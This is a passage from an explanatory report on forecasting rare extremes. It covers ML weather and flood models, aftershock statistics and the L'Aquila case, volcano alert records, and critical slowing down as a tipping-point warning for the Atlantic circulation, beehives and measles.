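The ensemble result and Sun and colleagues' experiment can both be right, because they concern different kinds of unprecedented event. A temperature that breaks London's record for July may be ordinary in Madrid, so a model trained on global data has many similar days in its training set. Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones worldwide from the training data. Wessel and colleagues tested one year and one variable, and acknowledge that their results don't rule out limits beyond the training data. The cyclone experiment is more relevant to an event with nothing similar anywhere in the record, though it covers only one older model.

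One possible remedy is to add artificial extremes to the training data. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used an algorithm to find small changes to a real storm's starting conditions that would make its outcome more extreme. They turned Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, into a storm that struck the US east coast as Sandy did in 2012, but with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. KIT (2026), the German institute where Zhang works, lists simulated extremes and hybrids of learned and physical models among several remedies. Training on simulated storms would help only if they were realistic, which is hard to check for storms nobody has observed.

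### Forecasting rivers that nobody measures

A flood forecast needs a second model to estimate river flow from rain. The usual kind simulates how water soaks into the ground, runs off and collects in channels. Engineers adjust it to each river using long gauge records, which many poorer countries lack.

Google's river model is a neural network that learns from many rivers at once. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and Dube, 2024) describes its inputs, which are past weather, the weather forecast and fixed features of the land, such as its area, slope and soil. Its internal memory lets it account for snow and wet ground left by earlier weather. It uses data from rivers with gauges to learn how each kind of land responds to rain, then applies this to similar land without gauges. PreventionWeb's *AI could help predict floods where traditional methods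 struggle* explains that the model trained on data from 5,680 gauges and predicts the flow for each of the next seven days.

To simulate rivers without gauges, the researchers withheld a gauge's records during training and used them only to check the forecasts. The model's five-day forecasts of extreme floods were at least as reliable as same-day forecasts from the Global Flood Awareness System, a leading physics-based system run by the EU's Copernicus programme. Its forecasts of floods that occur once every five years on average were also about as accurate as the older system's forecasts of yearly floods. Google used the model to publish forecasts in more than 80 countries.

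Five extra days could be enough to move people, livestock and stored food, if people act on the warning. But the result is a comparison with another system whose forecasts for ungauged rivers were weak. It does not show that the false alarm ratio is low enough to justify an evacuation.

The rarer a flood is, the harder it is to train a model to forecast it and to test the forecasts. A 40-year record has a 67 per cent chance of containing no flood of the size expected once in 100 years. Pooling records from thousands of rivers helps because some river will have had such a flood, just as Atlantic hurricanes helped FourCastNet in the Pacific. It can't make up for a cause that the model's inputs leave out. The Bhote Koshi flood of August 2026 probably began with a collapse of ice and rock, so a model that predicts daily flow from the weather would have had little chance of forecasting it.

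## Can earthquakes, eruptions and landslides be forecast before they start?

Nobody can yet predict a particular earthquake. Weather forecasts start from measurements of the air, but the stress and friction that decide when a fault breaks lie kilometres underground, where seismologists can't measure them, and nobody has found another method that works. Eruptions and some landslides are easier to predict, because the ground often moves faster and faster for days or weeks beforehand.

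### The search for precursors

In laboratory experiments, rock expands slightly just before it breaks, which changes the speed of seismic waves passing through it. In the 1970s many seismologists expected to predict earthquakes by detecting this change in the field, but precise tests with quarry blasts found no sign of it. Researchers have reported about 400 other possible precursors, including radon gas, electrical signals and strange animal behaviour, but none has proved reliable.

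Researchers usually started from an earthquake and looked back for an unusual signal. Like Caine's landslide curve, this approach left out the occasions when the same signal appeared and nothing happened. In *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011), a review of the field for the Italian government, the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting for Civil Protection found no significant correlation between radon and earthquakes. Researchers had linked some radon signals to earthquakes up to 1,000 km away and months later.

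Small earthquakes sometimes precede a large one. *Developing, Testing, and Communicating Earthquake Forecasts* (Mizrahi, Dallo and colleagues, 2024) explains that these foreshocks have no known physical difference from other earthquakes. Seismologists can therefore identify them only after the larger earthquake has happened. Many large earthquakes have no detectable foreshocks, and many bursts of small earthquakes end without a large one. Between 1980 and 2019, more than 10 per cent of earthquakes of magnitude 6 or above were followed by a larger one within 60 days and 100 km.

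### How one earthquake raises the chance of others

Earthquakes cluster, and this is the most predictable thing about them. The standard model of clustering is the Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence (ETAS) model, which the Japanese statistician Yosihiko Ogata introduced in 1988. Each earthquake can trigger others, which can trigger more, as infected people infect others. The expected rate of earthquakes at time t and place (x, y) is

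λ(t, x, y) = μ + Σ k(mᵢ) × g(t − tᵢ) × f(mᵢ, x − xᵢ, y − yᵢ)

Here μ is the background rate of earthquakes, those that no earlier one triggered. The sum Σ adds a contribution from each earlier earthquake i, which had magnitude mᵢ and struck at time tᵢ and place (xᵢ, yᵢ).

The term k(mᵢ) is the number of aftershocks to expect from an earthquake of that magnitude. It typically grows about tenfold with each unit, so a magnitude 6 earthquake triggers ten times as many aftershocks as a magnitude 5. The term g describes how their rate falls with time, usually in proportion to

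1 ÷ (t − tᵢ + c)^p

where p is close to 1 and c is between a few seconds and a few minutes. Ten days after an earthquake, the rate is therefore about a tenth of what it was after one day. The term f spreads the aftershocks over the map, with most of them close to the earthquake that triggered them.

Like other earthquakes, aftershocks become about ten times rarer with each unit increase in magnitude. Suppose one day after a magnitude 6 earthquake, aftershocks of magnitude 3 or more are occurring at a rate of 20 a day. About one in 1,000 of them will be magnitude 6 or more, so the chance of another earthquake that large is about 2 per cent a day. Ten days after the earthquake, the chance has fallen to 0.2 per cent a day.

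The equation accounts only for earthquakes that have already happened. To forecast the coming week, seismologists must also account for aftershocks of earthquakes that haven't happened yet, so they simulate many possible sequences and count how often a large earthquake occurs.

### What tests on future earthquakes found

Seismologists trust prospective tests most, in which they fix the model and the rules before the earthquakes happen. This is stricter than an ordinary out-of-sample test, because knowing about an earthquake can influence a modeller even if the model never uses data from it. When researchers tested long-term forecasts for California on earthquakes from 2011 to 2020, none was significantly more informative than a simple benchmark, although tests on past data had suggested that some would be.

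Italy has one of the longest prospective records of short-term forecasts. Its system combines two versions of ETAS with a related model and gives the weekly chance of an earthquake of magnitude 4 or more in each of 8,993 cells, roughly 10 km across. Spassiani, Falcone and colleagues (2023), in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting in Italy*, tested the forecasts from January 2013 to May 2020. They treated each forecast for one cell and one week as a separate occasion and tried different alarm thresholds. Two of them give these results:

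| Alarm when the weekly chance exceeds | Share of occasions with an alarm | Hit rate | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0028% | 24% | 95% | 1 in about 4,300 |
| 0.01% | about 5% | about 80% | 1 in about 1,100 |

The hit rates show that the forecasts contain real information, but some of that information is just that the Apennines have more earthquakes than the rest of Italy. A map of past earthquakes would also beat alarms placed at random. And because the forecasts overlap, the 1,792 hits and misses come from only 172 earthquakes.

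The 2016 Italian earthquake sequence shows where such a model helps. The first large shock, near Amatrice in August, had no strong activity before it. The largest struck near Norcia in October, after two months of aftershocks and two strong shocks four days earlier. In the cell containing Norcia, the simulated chance of a magnitude 4 earthquake exceeded about 35 per cent in the highest one per cent of forecasts. But the model forecast too few earthquakes just after the strongest shocks. Spassiani and colleagues attribute this to missing data, because the shaking from a large earthquake hides smaller ones that the model uses as input.

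*Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* covers a test with many more models, 27 in all, which produced over 50,000 next-day forecasts between 2007 and 2018. In preliminary results from the same project, Bayona, in *A Decade of Prospective Evaluations of One-Day Seismicity Forecasts for California*, reports that most models forecast too many earthquakes, especially in quiet periods, but forecast their locations consistently. Serafini (2026) found that UCERF3-ETAS, a newer model, improved on the older ones in most periods. But it did no better than some of them, or did worse, during swarms (series of earthquakes with no dominant shock), and officials facing a swarm are often those who most want to know whether a larger earthquake is coming.

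Neural networks have not yet clearly improved earthquake forecasts. *EarthquakeNPP* (2024) compared several with ETAS, but only two could generate simulated earthquakes fast enough to be run through seismologists' standard tests, and neither forecast magnitudes. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026) shows that an apparent improvement can depend on the random numbers used to start training. Five of the six effects in the study's first version changed sign when the researchers retrained the network with different starting numbers.

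### A hundredfold rise to less than one per cent

Across all the Italian forecasts, the chance of a magnitude 4 earthquake in a given cell and week was 0.00585 per cent. A hundredfold rise brings it to only about 0.6 per cent. A town that evacuated after every such rise would evacuate about 170 times for each earthquake, and most magnitude 4 earthquakes do little damage. For earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more, a hundredfold rise brings the chance to about 0.006 per cent. Mizrahi and colleagues note that before a large earthquake, none of the models that government agencies use can give probabilities that decision-makers would consider high.

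Officials in L'Aquila, in central Italy, faced this problem in March 2009. Small earthquakes had been shaking the city for months. Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician who measured radon, was warning of a large one, and an alarm for Sulmona, about 50 km away, had just proved false. A magnitude 4.1 earthquake struck on 30 March.

The risk that day can be roughly estimated. In central Italy, 9.5 per cent of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more are followed by a larger one within 48 hours and 30 km. If that rate also held for the magnitude 4.1 earthquake, the chance of one reaching magnitude 6 would be about 0.1 per cent, since about one in 80 of the larger earthquakes would reach that magnitude. That is about 200 times the average for an area of that size in Italy, though L'Aquila's normal risk is above average.

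On 31 March the government's Major Risks Commission met in the city. The scientists considered a large earthquake unlikely but did not rule it out. Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the Civil Protection Department, told a television interviewer that the situation was favourable because the small earthquakes were releasing energy. He was wrong, because it takes about 1,000 magnitude 4 earthquakes to release as much energy as one of magnitude 6, and each small earthquake makes a larger one slightly more likely. On 6 April a magnitude 6.1 earthquake killed about 300 people.

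Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers with manslaughter over the reassurance, not for failing to predict the earthquake. Relatives testified that people who would normally have gone outside after a tremor had stayed in bed. In 2012 a court sentenced all seven to six years in prison. In 2014 an appeal court reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended, and acquitted the other six. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

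In March 2009, it would have been accurate to say that the risk was much higher than usual but still very low. That would not justify evacuating a city, but it might justify sleeping elsewhere for people in fragile buildings who could easily do so. Italy's system now calculates such probabilities every day, but as of 2023 the public could not see them. Spassiani and colleagues name scientists' unclear legal responsibilities as a major obstacle to releasing them.

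### Japan tells everyone

Japan publishes its advisories. Its meteorological agency used to issue aftershock forecasts that ignored the possibility of a larger earthquake. In April 2016, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck Kumamoto 28 hours after a magnitude 6.5. The agency then stopped issuing such forecasts for the first week after an earthquake.

On 8 August 2024 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck off Kyushu, at the edge of the Nankai Trough, where earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more have repeatedly devastated Japan's Pacific coast. The Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first advisory for a possible megaquake there. It estimated the chance of one within a week at about 0.4 per cent, because six of 1,437 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more worldwide had been followed within a week by one of about magnitude 8 or more in the same area. The official long-term estimate for the trough, 70 to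 80 per cent in 30 years, works out at about 0.1 per cent a week.

The government asked people to check their supplies and escape routes but to carry on with daily life. Many took more precautions than that. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida cancelled a trip to Central Asia, some towns closed their beaches in the holiday season, travellers cancelled hotel bookings, and shoppers emptied shelves of water and rice. Railways slowed some high-speed trains. The advisory ended after a week without a megaquake, as expected. If the estimate is right, about 240 such advisories will end without a megaquake for each one that is followed by one.

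In December 2025 a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Aomori led to a similar advisory for Japan's north-eastern coast, under a separate scheme. The stated chance of a magnitude 8 earthquake within a week was about 1 per cent. A magnitude 6.9 earthquake followed four days later, but nothing larger came before the advisory ended. Such advisories are hard to dismiss because a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan on 9 March 2011, two days before the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake.

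Under the cost-loss rule, a 0.4 per cent chance justifies a precaution that costs less than 1/250 of the loss it would prevent. Checking a water supply easily meets that test, but closing a resort for a week may not.

### Extrapolating to the moment of failure

Slopes and volcanoes sometimes allow an actual date. In 1985 the Japanese researcher Teruki Fukuzono published experiments in which he watered artificial slopes until they collapsed. The faster a slope was moving, the faster it sped up. The American geologist Barry Voight extended the relation to volcanoes and other materials in the late 1980s:

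acceleration = A × speed^α

Here A and α are numbers fitted to the measurements. In the standard case α is 2, and one divided by the speed falls in a straight line over time. The calculated speed becomes infinite when the line reaches zero, and forecasters take this as the time of failure. For a volcano, they can use the daily number of small earthquakes instead of the speed of the ground.

Suppose a slope moves 10 mm a day, and five days later 20 mm a day. The inverse speed has fallen from 0.1 to 0.05. If it keeps falling at that rate, it will reach zero on day ten, and the speed will be 50 mm a day on day eight and 100 on day nine. But the first two measurements also fit a speed that doubles every five days (the case where α is 1), which would be only about 30 mm a day on day eight and would never become infinite.

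Measurement errors matter most at the start, when a warning would be most useful. On day one the same slope should move 11.1 mm a day. If a forecaster had only the measurements from day zero and day one, and the second was 10 per cent too high, the line would reach zero on day 5.5. If it was 10 per cent too low, the slope would not appear to be speeding up. If the second measurement were taken on day five instead, the same errors would give dates of day 9.2 and day 11.3. Averaging over several days reduces the errors but delays the forecast.

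The method also assumes that whatever drives the movement will continue. If the rain stops and the slope's speed steadies at 20 mm a day, the inverse speed stays at 0.05 and the forecast failure never happens. The measurements up to day five would be the same whether the slope later failed or steadied, so a forecaster could not distinguish the two outcomes by fitting those measurements more carefully. Magma can likewise stop before it reaches the surface. Many published successes are fits made after a collapse, when the analyst already knows that the slope failed and when.

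### How often volcano warnings come in time

Few observatories rely on a single curve. Most weigh earthquakes, ground movement and gas, and announce the result as an alert level. Winson, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises*, compared these levels with 194 eruptions of 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013:

| What the observatory did | Share of eruptions |
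|---|---|
| Did not raise the alert level | 39% |
| Raised it only after the eruption began | 39% |
| Raised it, then lowered it before the eruption | 3% |
| Raised it beforehand, but not to a high level | 14% |
| Raised it to a suitably high level beforehand | 5% |

The alert level was therefore above normal at the start of only 19 per cent of eruptions. Winson and colleagues also found that a third of all alerts ended without an eruption, but that total includes alerts raised after an eruption had begun. Without those, nearly 60 per cent ended with no eruption, so advance warnings are less certain than the overall figure suggests. The researchers regard the alerts that ended without an eruption as appropriate responses to real unrest. That is fair if the alert level describes the state of the volcano, but people who evacuated may still consider them false alarms.

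Observatories warned of larger eruptions more often. They had raised the alert level before about 30 per cent of those that scored at least 3 on the volcanic explosivity index, which runs from 0 to 8. Many of the missed eruptions were small bursts of ash or steam with few detectable signs beforehand. Observatories also raised the level before 29 per cent of eruptions at volcanoes with a blocked vent, compared with 15 per cent at those with an open one, probably because magma rising beneath a blocked vent has to break rock, which produces detectable signs.

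Alerts were more often suitable at volcanoes with better equipment. The share of suitable alerts was 14 per cent at volcanoes with one or two seismometers nearby and 43 per cent at those with three or four, plus better measurements of gas and ground movement. The comparison is imperfect because Winson and colleagues knew only each volcano's latest equipment, not what it had when it erupted.

In some of the misses, officials had detected activity but decided not to raise the alert level. At Sinabung in Indonesia in 2013, they did not go to the highest level even when ash rose 7 to 10 km, because few people on the ground were at risk. They waited until the lava dome was likely to collapse. Winson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that observatories were too cautious about raising alerts. They had found 151 eruptions with a late alert or none, and only five where officials withdrew the alert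 too early.

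## Are there general signs that a system is close to a tipping point?

The failure forecast method works on slopes that are already accelerating. Other systems look almost unchanged until they collapse. A clear lake can take in fertiliser from nearby farms for years and then suddenly turn murky. A system's tipping point is the level of stress beyond which it moves abruptly to a different state. The change is abrupt because of feedback, in which each loss causes a further loss. Removing the stress afterwards may not reverse the change.

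Researchers have looked for a warning sign that would work for lakes, ocean currents and bee colonies alike. The main candidate is critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears certain kinds of tipping point.

### Why recovery slows

A ball resting at the bottom of a valley rolls back after a small push. If the valley becomes shallower, the ball rolls back more slowly, and at the tipping point the valley disappears. The simplest equation for this is

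dx = −λx dt + σ dW

Here x is the system's distance from its resting state, and λ is the recovery rate. The term dW adds random disturbances at every instant, and σ is their strength. Without disturbances, x would shrink in proportion to exp(−λt). If λ is 1 per month, a displacement halves in three weeks. If λ is 0.25 per month, this takes nearly three months.

Slower recovery makes the fluctuations larger. Over a short time dt, recovery reduces the average of x² by 2λ times that average times dt, while the disturbances add σ² dt. The two effects balance when

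variance = σ² ÷ (2λ)

Slower recovery also makes each measurement more like the one before it. After an interval Δt, a fraction exp(−λΔt) of any displacement remains on average, because the new disturbances are as likely to push one way as the other. The correlation between successive measurements, called the autocorrelation, is therefore

autocorrelation = exp(−λΔt)

If λ falls from 1 to 0.25 per month, the variance quadruples and the monthly autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.78. Researchers can also solve the second formula for λ to estimate the recovery rate from a series of measurements, without disturbing the system.

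In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued that the same statistics should give warning of this kind of tipping point in ecosystems, the climate and elsewhere, because the same equation applies near the tipping point whatever the system is made of. Researchers could therefore use these statistics without a detailed model of the particular lake or ocean.

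However, the signal tends to come late. In the standard model of a tipping point, the saddle-node bifurcation, the recovery rate is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to the threshold, so it halves only after the stress has covered three-quarters of the distance. The fourfold rise in variance in the example would appear when only about 6 per cent of the distance was left.

### Finding the trend in a record

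Thompson and Sieber (2010) set out the usual procedure in *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation*. The analyst first interpolates the measurements so that they are evenly spaced in time, then subtracts a slowly moving average to remove the long-term trend and leave the fluctuations. Next, the analyst calculates the autocorrelation within a window covering part of the record, moves the window forward one step, and repeats until the window reaches the end.

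Kendall's tau measures how consistently the resulting numbers rise. It is the number of pairs in which the later value is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose five successive windows give autocorrelations of 0.40, 0.38, 0.45, 0.52 and 0.50. The later value is higher in eight of the ten pairs and lower in two, so tau is 0.6. Tau is 1 if the values rise at every step and about 0 if there is no trend.

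The analyst's choices can create or hide a signal. If the moving average changes too slowly, subtracting it leaves some of the trend in the data, which raises the autocorrelation. If it follows the data too closely, subtracting it removes the slow fluctuations that are evidence of slowing down. Neighbouring windows also share most of their measurements, so the calculated values drift gradually and tau can be high by chance.

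Short records are a harder problem. With 60 monthly measurements, an estimate of an autocorrelation near 0.37 has a typical error of about 0.12. If the recovery rate fell from 1 to 0.8 per month, the autocorrelation would rise only to 0.45, a change smaller than that error. Halving the error would take four times as many measurements.

Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from ancient climate shifts. Thompson and Sieber describe a 2008 study in which Vasilis Dakos and colleagues examined eight such shifts, including the ends of four ice ages and North Africa's change from savanna to desert about 5,000 years ago. Autocorrelation rose significantly before all eight. But the study covered only periods that ended in a shift, which is the same weakness found in the search for earthquake precursors.

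### The prosecutor's fallacy

*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares the problem of interpreting warning signals to a Californian criminal case. A mathematics instructor testified that a randomly chosen person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The lower courts convicted a man who matched it, but the state's supreme court reversed the decision in 1968. Among millions of people, several may match a description, so a person who matches may still be innocent. Similarly, a signal may appear before most collapses and still be a poor predictor of collapse, because it can also appear in systems that don't collapse.

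Boettiger and Hastings also showed that choosing records that end in collapse can produce a signal even when no tipping point was approaching. They simulated an animal population that usually returns to a stable size but dies out if it falls below a critical number. The rules for birth and death rates never changed, so the population was never moving towards a tipping point, but it still collapsed by chance in 266 runs. They calculated the variance and autocorrelation in moving windows over the data from just before each collapse, then compared the values of tau with those from all the runs. Many of the collapsing populations showed much stronger upward trends.

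The reason is that a population can reach the critical number by chance only through a rapid series of losses. During this series, each count is close to the last and far from the normal size, which raises the autocorrelation and the variance. The signal was misleading even though these populations did collapse, because when a forecaster would have had to issue the warning, the population was still much more likely to recover than to die out. In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), the same researchers found that any unusually large excursion raises the variance, whether or not a collapse follows.

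Fitting an explicit model of an approaching tipping point worked better in this test and gave no false signal in any of the 266 runs. Experiments with many copies of the same system avoid the fallacy because researchers can count the copies that did not collapse. Researchers can run these experiments on laboratory populations and sometimes on whole lakes, but not on an ocean.

### When the theory does not apply

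A chance collapse is only one of the ways a system can tip without slowing down first. Chekroun and Lucarini (2026), in *Beyond Critical Slowing Down*, distinguish five kinds of tipping, and the standard theory covers only one of them:

| Kind of tipping | What happens | Does the theory predict slower recovery beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Bifurcation | A slowly growing stress reaches the level at which the present state stops being stable | Yes |
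| Noise-induced | Random fluctuations happen to carry the system into another state | No |
| Phase-space | A disturbance moves the system into the range of another state, although the stress has hardly changed | No |
| Rate-induced | The stress changes too fast for the system to adjust | Not reliably |
| Shock | One large, sudden disturbance pushes the system into another state | No |

Even with a bifurcation, the signal can come too late if the stress grows quickly. In *Predicting tipping points*, Lohmann (2026) simulated a system whose stress took about 15 times the system's initial recovery time to reach the threshold. The variance and autocorrelation rose sharply only long after the stress had passed the threshold, shortly before the system tipped. Lohmann obtained this signal by comparing 10,000 simulations at each moment. It was much weaker when he estimated it from single records,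 as an observer of the real climate must. A system that has passed the threshold but not yet tipped may still recover if the stress falls in time.

A rising signal can also have causes other than a tipping point. If the disturbances become twice as strong, the variance quadruples even if the recovery rate stays the same. Analysts therefore look for a rise in autocorrelation as well, but better instruments can cause that. Suppose the true autocorrelation is 0.5, and errors in the early measurements have as much variance as the real fluctuations. The measured autocorrelation is then only 0.25, and it rises to 0.5 when better instruments remove the errors.

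Even a genuine slowdown in recovery doesn't always lead to an abrupt change. Thompson and Sieber distinguish "dangerous" bifurcations, where the system jumps to another state and does not return when the stress is removed, from "safe" ones, where it changes gradually and reversibly. Recovery slows before most bifurcations, so the slowdown alone cannot show which kind is coming.

In *From trends to optimized forecasts*, Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) list the conditions the method needs. The system must be moving slowly towards a bifurcation under a stress that grows in a consistent way. The disturbances must be small and simple, and the data must be plentiful and accurate. The researchers note that it is often unclear how to check whether a system meets these conditions. They also argue that nobody can measure the skill of a warning with no time limit, because a tipping point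 that has not arrived may still arrive later.

### Hidden directions and persistent noise

Most real systems have many variables, and the one scientists can measure may not be the one losing stability. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, studied a measurement that mixes two fluctuations. One comes from the part of the system approaching a tipping point and grows in variance, while the other is unrelated and its variance stays the same.

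Suppose a measurement combines a critical part, which contributes one unit of variance at first, with an unrelated part, which contributes nine. When the variance of the critical part has quadrupled, the total has risen only from 10 to 13. If an analyst needs a 50 per cent increase to detect a change, the variance of the critical part has to grow sixfold. In the saddle-node model, that happens when less than 3 per cent of the original distance to the tipping point remains. By measuring the critical part directly, the analyst would detect the change with 44 per cent of the distance left. An analyst who mistakes the mixed measurement for a direct one will also think the tipping point is further away than it is.

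Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen then considered red noise, in which disturbances persist instead of changing at random from one instant to the next. A warm month at sea, for instance, makes another warm month likely. The signals remain under red noise, and the variance rises even faster. But successive measurements are more alike, so each adds less information and the analyst needs a longer window. This may make the rise harder to detect than with ordinary noise. They concluded that the absence of a signal is not evidence that a system is far from tipping.

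### The dispute over the Atlantic circulation

The best-known attempt to predict the date of a future tipping point concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north at the surface. There the water cools, sinks and returns south at depth. Salt helps it sink by making it denser. If the current weakens, it carries less salt north, so less water sinks and the current weakens further. Fresh water from melting ice could start this process.

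In 2023 the same two Copenhagen researchers, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen, published *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*. They estimated that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century if emissions stayed on their current path. Besides looking for a rising trend, they fitted a model with a tipping point to past sea surface temperatures, which they used as a substitute for the circulation's strength, and calculated when the model would reach that point.

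The date therefore depends on three assumptions: that the circulation is approaching a saddle-node bifurcation, that the stress on it has grown in a regular way, and that the temperature record reflects the part of the circulation that is losing stability. In 2024 Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues replied that the uncertainties are too large to predict from historical data when major parts of the Earth system will tip.

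Lohmann's 2026 review shows how much depends on the kind of bifurcation. In some simple models, the circulation loses stability through a Hopf bifurcation instead, and the recovery rate falls in a straight line as the stress grows, rather than following a square root as in the saddle-node model. Suppose the recovery rate has fallen by 20 per cent in 50 years and the stress grows steadily. The tipping point is about 90 years away in the saddle-node model, but 200 years away if the rate falls in a straight line. The two curves are nearly the same until late in the process, so a short and noisy record can't show which is right.

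The choice of measurement is just as uncertain. In several detailed climate models, the amount of water the ocean circulation carries shows no warning signal before the circulation collapses. Studies of one simulated collapse found decreasing fluctuations in about as many regions and variables as increasing ones. Records of the real ocean also show increases and decreases close together. An analyst who searches many such records will find increasing fluctuations in at least one, even if nothing is about to tip.

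Carbon dioxide is also rising quickly relative to how slowly the deep ocean changes, so the circulation may be far from the balanced state that the theory assumes. The circulation may also have more than two stable states. In one simple model, the sinking stops in only one of two northern regions. A slowdown would then correctly signal a coming change, but the change might be only partial.

Lohmann calls the resulting problem a catch-22. Scientists would need a realistic ocean model to confirm that a statistical signal comes from critical slowing down and to find out what state would follow. But generic signals were attractive mainly because they did not require such a model. Past events are little help, because nobody has observed a collapse of this kind under human-caused warming.

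The criticism is of the predicted date and doesn't show that the circulation is safe. Some current climate models simulate a collapse within the next two centuries. The 2026 work on hidden directions suggests one way a date based on indirect measurements could be too late. Lohmann would accept a signal as one of several lines of evidence if it came from a variable that theory and realistic models had identified beforehand. The Ditlevsens still think fitting a full model is more promising than tracking variance and autocorrelation. Neither position supports planning around a particular year.

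### A test on ten beehives

Researchers can compare bee colonies that die with colonies that survive, which they cannot do with the Atlantic. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) examined whether critical slowing down should occur in a failing colony, whether it would be detectable, and whether it would predict which colonies die.

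The researchers began with three published models of a bee colony. In all three, the colony shrinks as more foraging bees die, and it disappears when the death rate reaches a critical value. The colony also recovers more slowly as the death rate nears that value, so a warning signal should exist. The researchers then simulated one of the models at ten death rates, from low to nearly critical, and looked for a trend in variance and autocorrelation. With one year of data at each rate, they found no lasting significant signal, however often they sampled. With much longer records, the signal became significant after about 1,600 days, but more than four years is far too long for a beekeeper to wait.

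The change was small, which helps to explain this result. Across the ten death rates, the recovery rate fell from 0.078 to 0.056 per day, so the daily autocorrelation should have risen from about 0.925 to 0.946. With 365 daily values, the typical error in each estimate of the autocorrelation is about as large as that rise.

The real data came from ten hives in northern Italy in 2018. Five colonies were infested with *Varroa*, a parasitic mite, and received no treatment. The other five, 4 km away, received treatment that kept the mites at very low levels, and all five survived. The paper's results section says the infested group collapsed, but its methods section mentions one infested colony that did not. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes from August to November. Healthy bees keep the hive near 35°C in summer, so temperature is a rough guide to the state of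 the colony.

The researchers calculated each indicator using only the data available up to that day, as a beekeeper would have to. They then measured how well its trend separated the colonies that died from those that survived, using the AUC, for which 0.5 is chance:

| Indicator | AUC from daily averages | AUC from 20-minute readings |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
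| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in healthy ones. The best indicator was a fall in the average temperature, which is unrelated to critical slowing down. But at the threshold that best balanced hits and false alarms, the daily averages eventually triggered a warning in three of the five infested hives and in all five healthy ones. Warnings in the healthy hives tended to come later, relative to the autumn drop in temperature, so the timing of a warning may be informative. The researchers could not calculate a lead time because they did not know exactly when each colony died.

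These scores are imprecise because there were so few hives. If each colony counts once, an indicator with no predictive value would score between about 0.3 and 0.7 two times in three. All six results in the table fall in that range, so the test can't show that temperature is better than variance, or that variance is worse than chance. All the infested hives were also at one site and all the healthy ones at another, so any difference between the sites could have affected the comparison. The failure in the simulations is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the number of hives.

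Hive temperature also does not meet several of the theory's conditions. Its fluctuations were mostly red noise, and some colonies lost bees while their temperature stayed stable. Deaths from mites or bad weather can rise quickly. Proverbio and colleagues suggest measuring the strength of the colony directly, but this currently requires inspecting the combs by hand, which is slow and disturbs the bees.

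### Lakes and measles

Some early support for the idea came from a 2011 experiment on a whole lake, in which Stephen Carpenter and colleagues reported early warnings. But in 2023 Duncan O'Brien and colleagues concluded that the signals have limited applicability to real lake data. Proverbio and colleagues cite that work as evidence that some widely accepted examples of sudden ecological change may not have been the kind of tipping point the theory covers, which would explain why the signals failed in those cases.

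Infectious diseases have a well-defined threshold. Outbreaks die out when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. As vaccination falls and this average rises towards one, small outbreaks take longer to fade, which is a form of critical slowing down. Arnold and Ferrari (2025), in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals*, simulated measles in a population of 500,000. In 100 simulations they lowered the vaccination rate until the disease reached the threshold, and in 100 others they kept the rate high.

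With a perfect test for measles, the trend in variance separated the two groups with an AUC of about 0.70. The researchers then added other illnesses that cause a rash and used a test that was right for 90 per cent of people with measles and 90 per cent of people without it. The AUC stayed at about 0.68 even when the other illnesses were seven times as common as measles, as long as their numbers were steady. But when the other illness came in large waves, as rubella does, every indicator's AUC was within 0.05 of 0.5, the level expected by chance, because false positives from those waves hid the measles signal.

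When the test was perfect, the average number of cases had an AUC of 0.68, almost as good as the variance. As with the hives, a simple count gave most of the available information. In 2026, John Drake and Pejman Rohani reported that they found no evidence of critical slowing down before real measles outbreaks in the United States between 2006 and 2025.

### Detectors trained on simulated collapses

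Variance and autocorrelation summarise only part of a record, so a neural network might find patterns they miss. Real collapses are too rare to train a network on, so in 2021 Thomas Bury and colleagues used artificial records from simulated systems, some of which were approaching a tipping point. The network learned to recognise whether a tipping point was coming and what kind it would be. In 2024 Yu Huang and colleagues applied deep learning to rate-induced tipping, for which the standard theory offers no reliable signal.

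According to *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025), learned detectors can find tipping points in artificial data, but researchers have scarcely tested them on real data. Good results are easier to get on simulations, because the training and test records share assumptions about noise and about how systems tip. Proverbio and colleagues doubt that a detector trained on simulations would work on hive temperatures, which fluctuate so differently from the usual simulated data. The weather model FourCastNet failed on the strongest cyclones when its training data contained none, and a detector could similarly fail on a kind of tipping that its makers did not simulate.

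More varied simulations would help, but researchers would still have to decide how often the simulated systems tip. If half of the training records end in a collapse, a detector may overestimate the risk wherever collapse is rare. Researchers can correct the probabilities only if they know the real base rate, and nobody knows it for an event such as the collapse of the Atlantic circulation.

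## How well do statistical models warn of financial crises, wars and epidemics?

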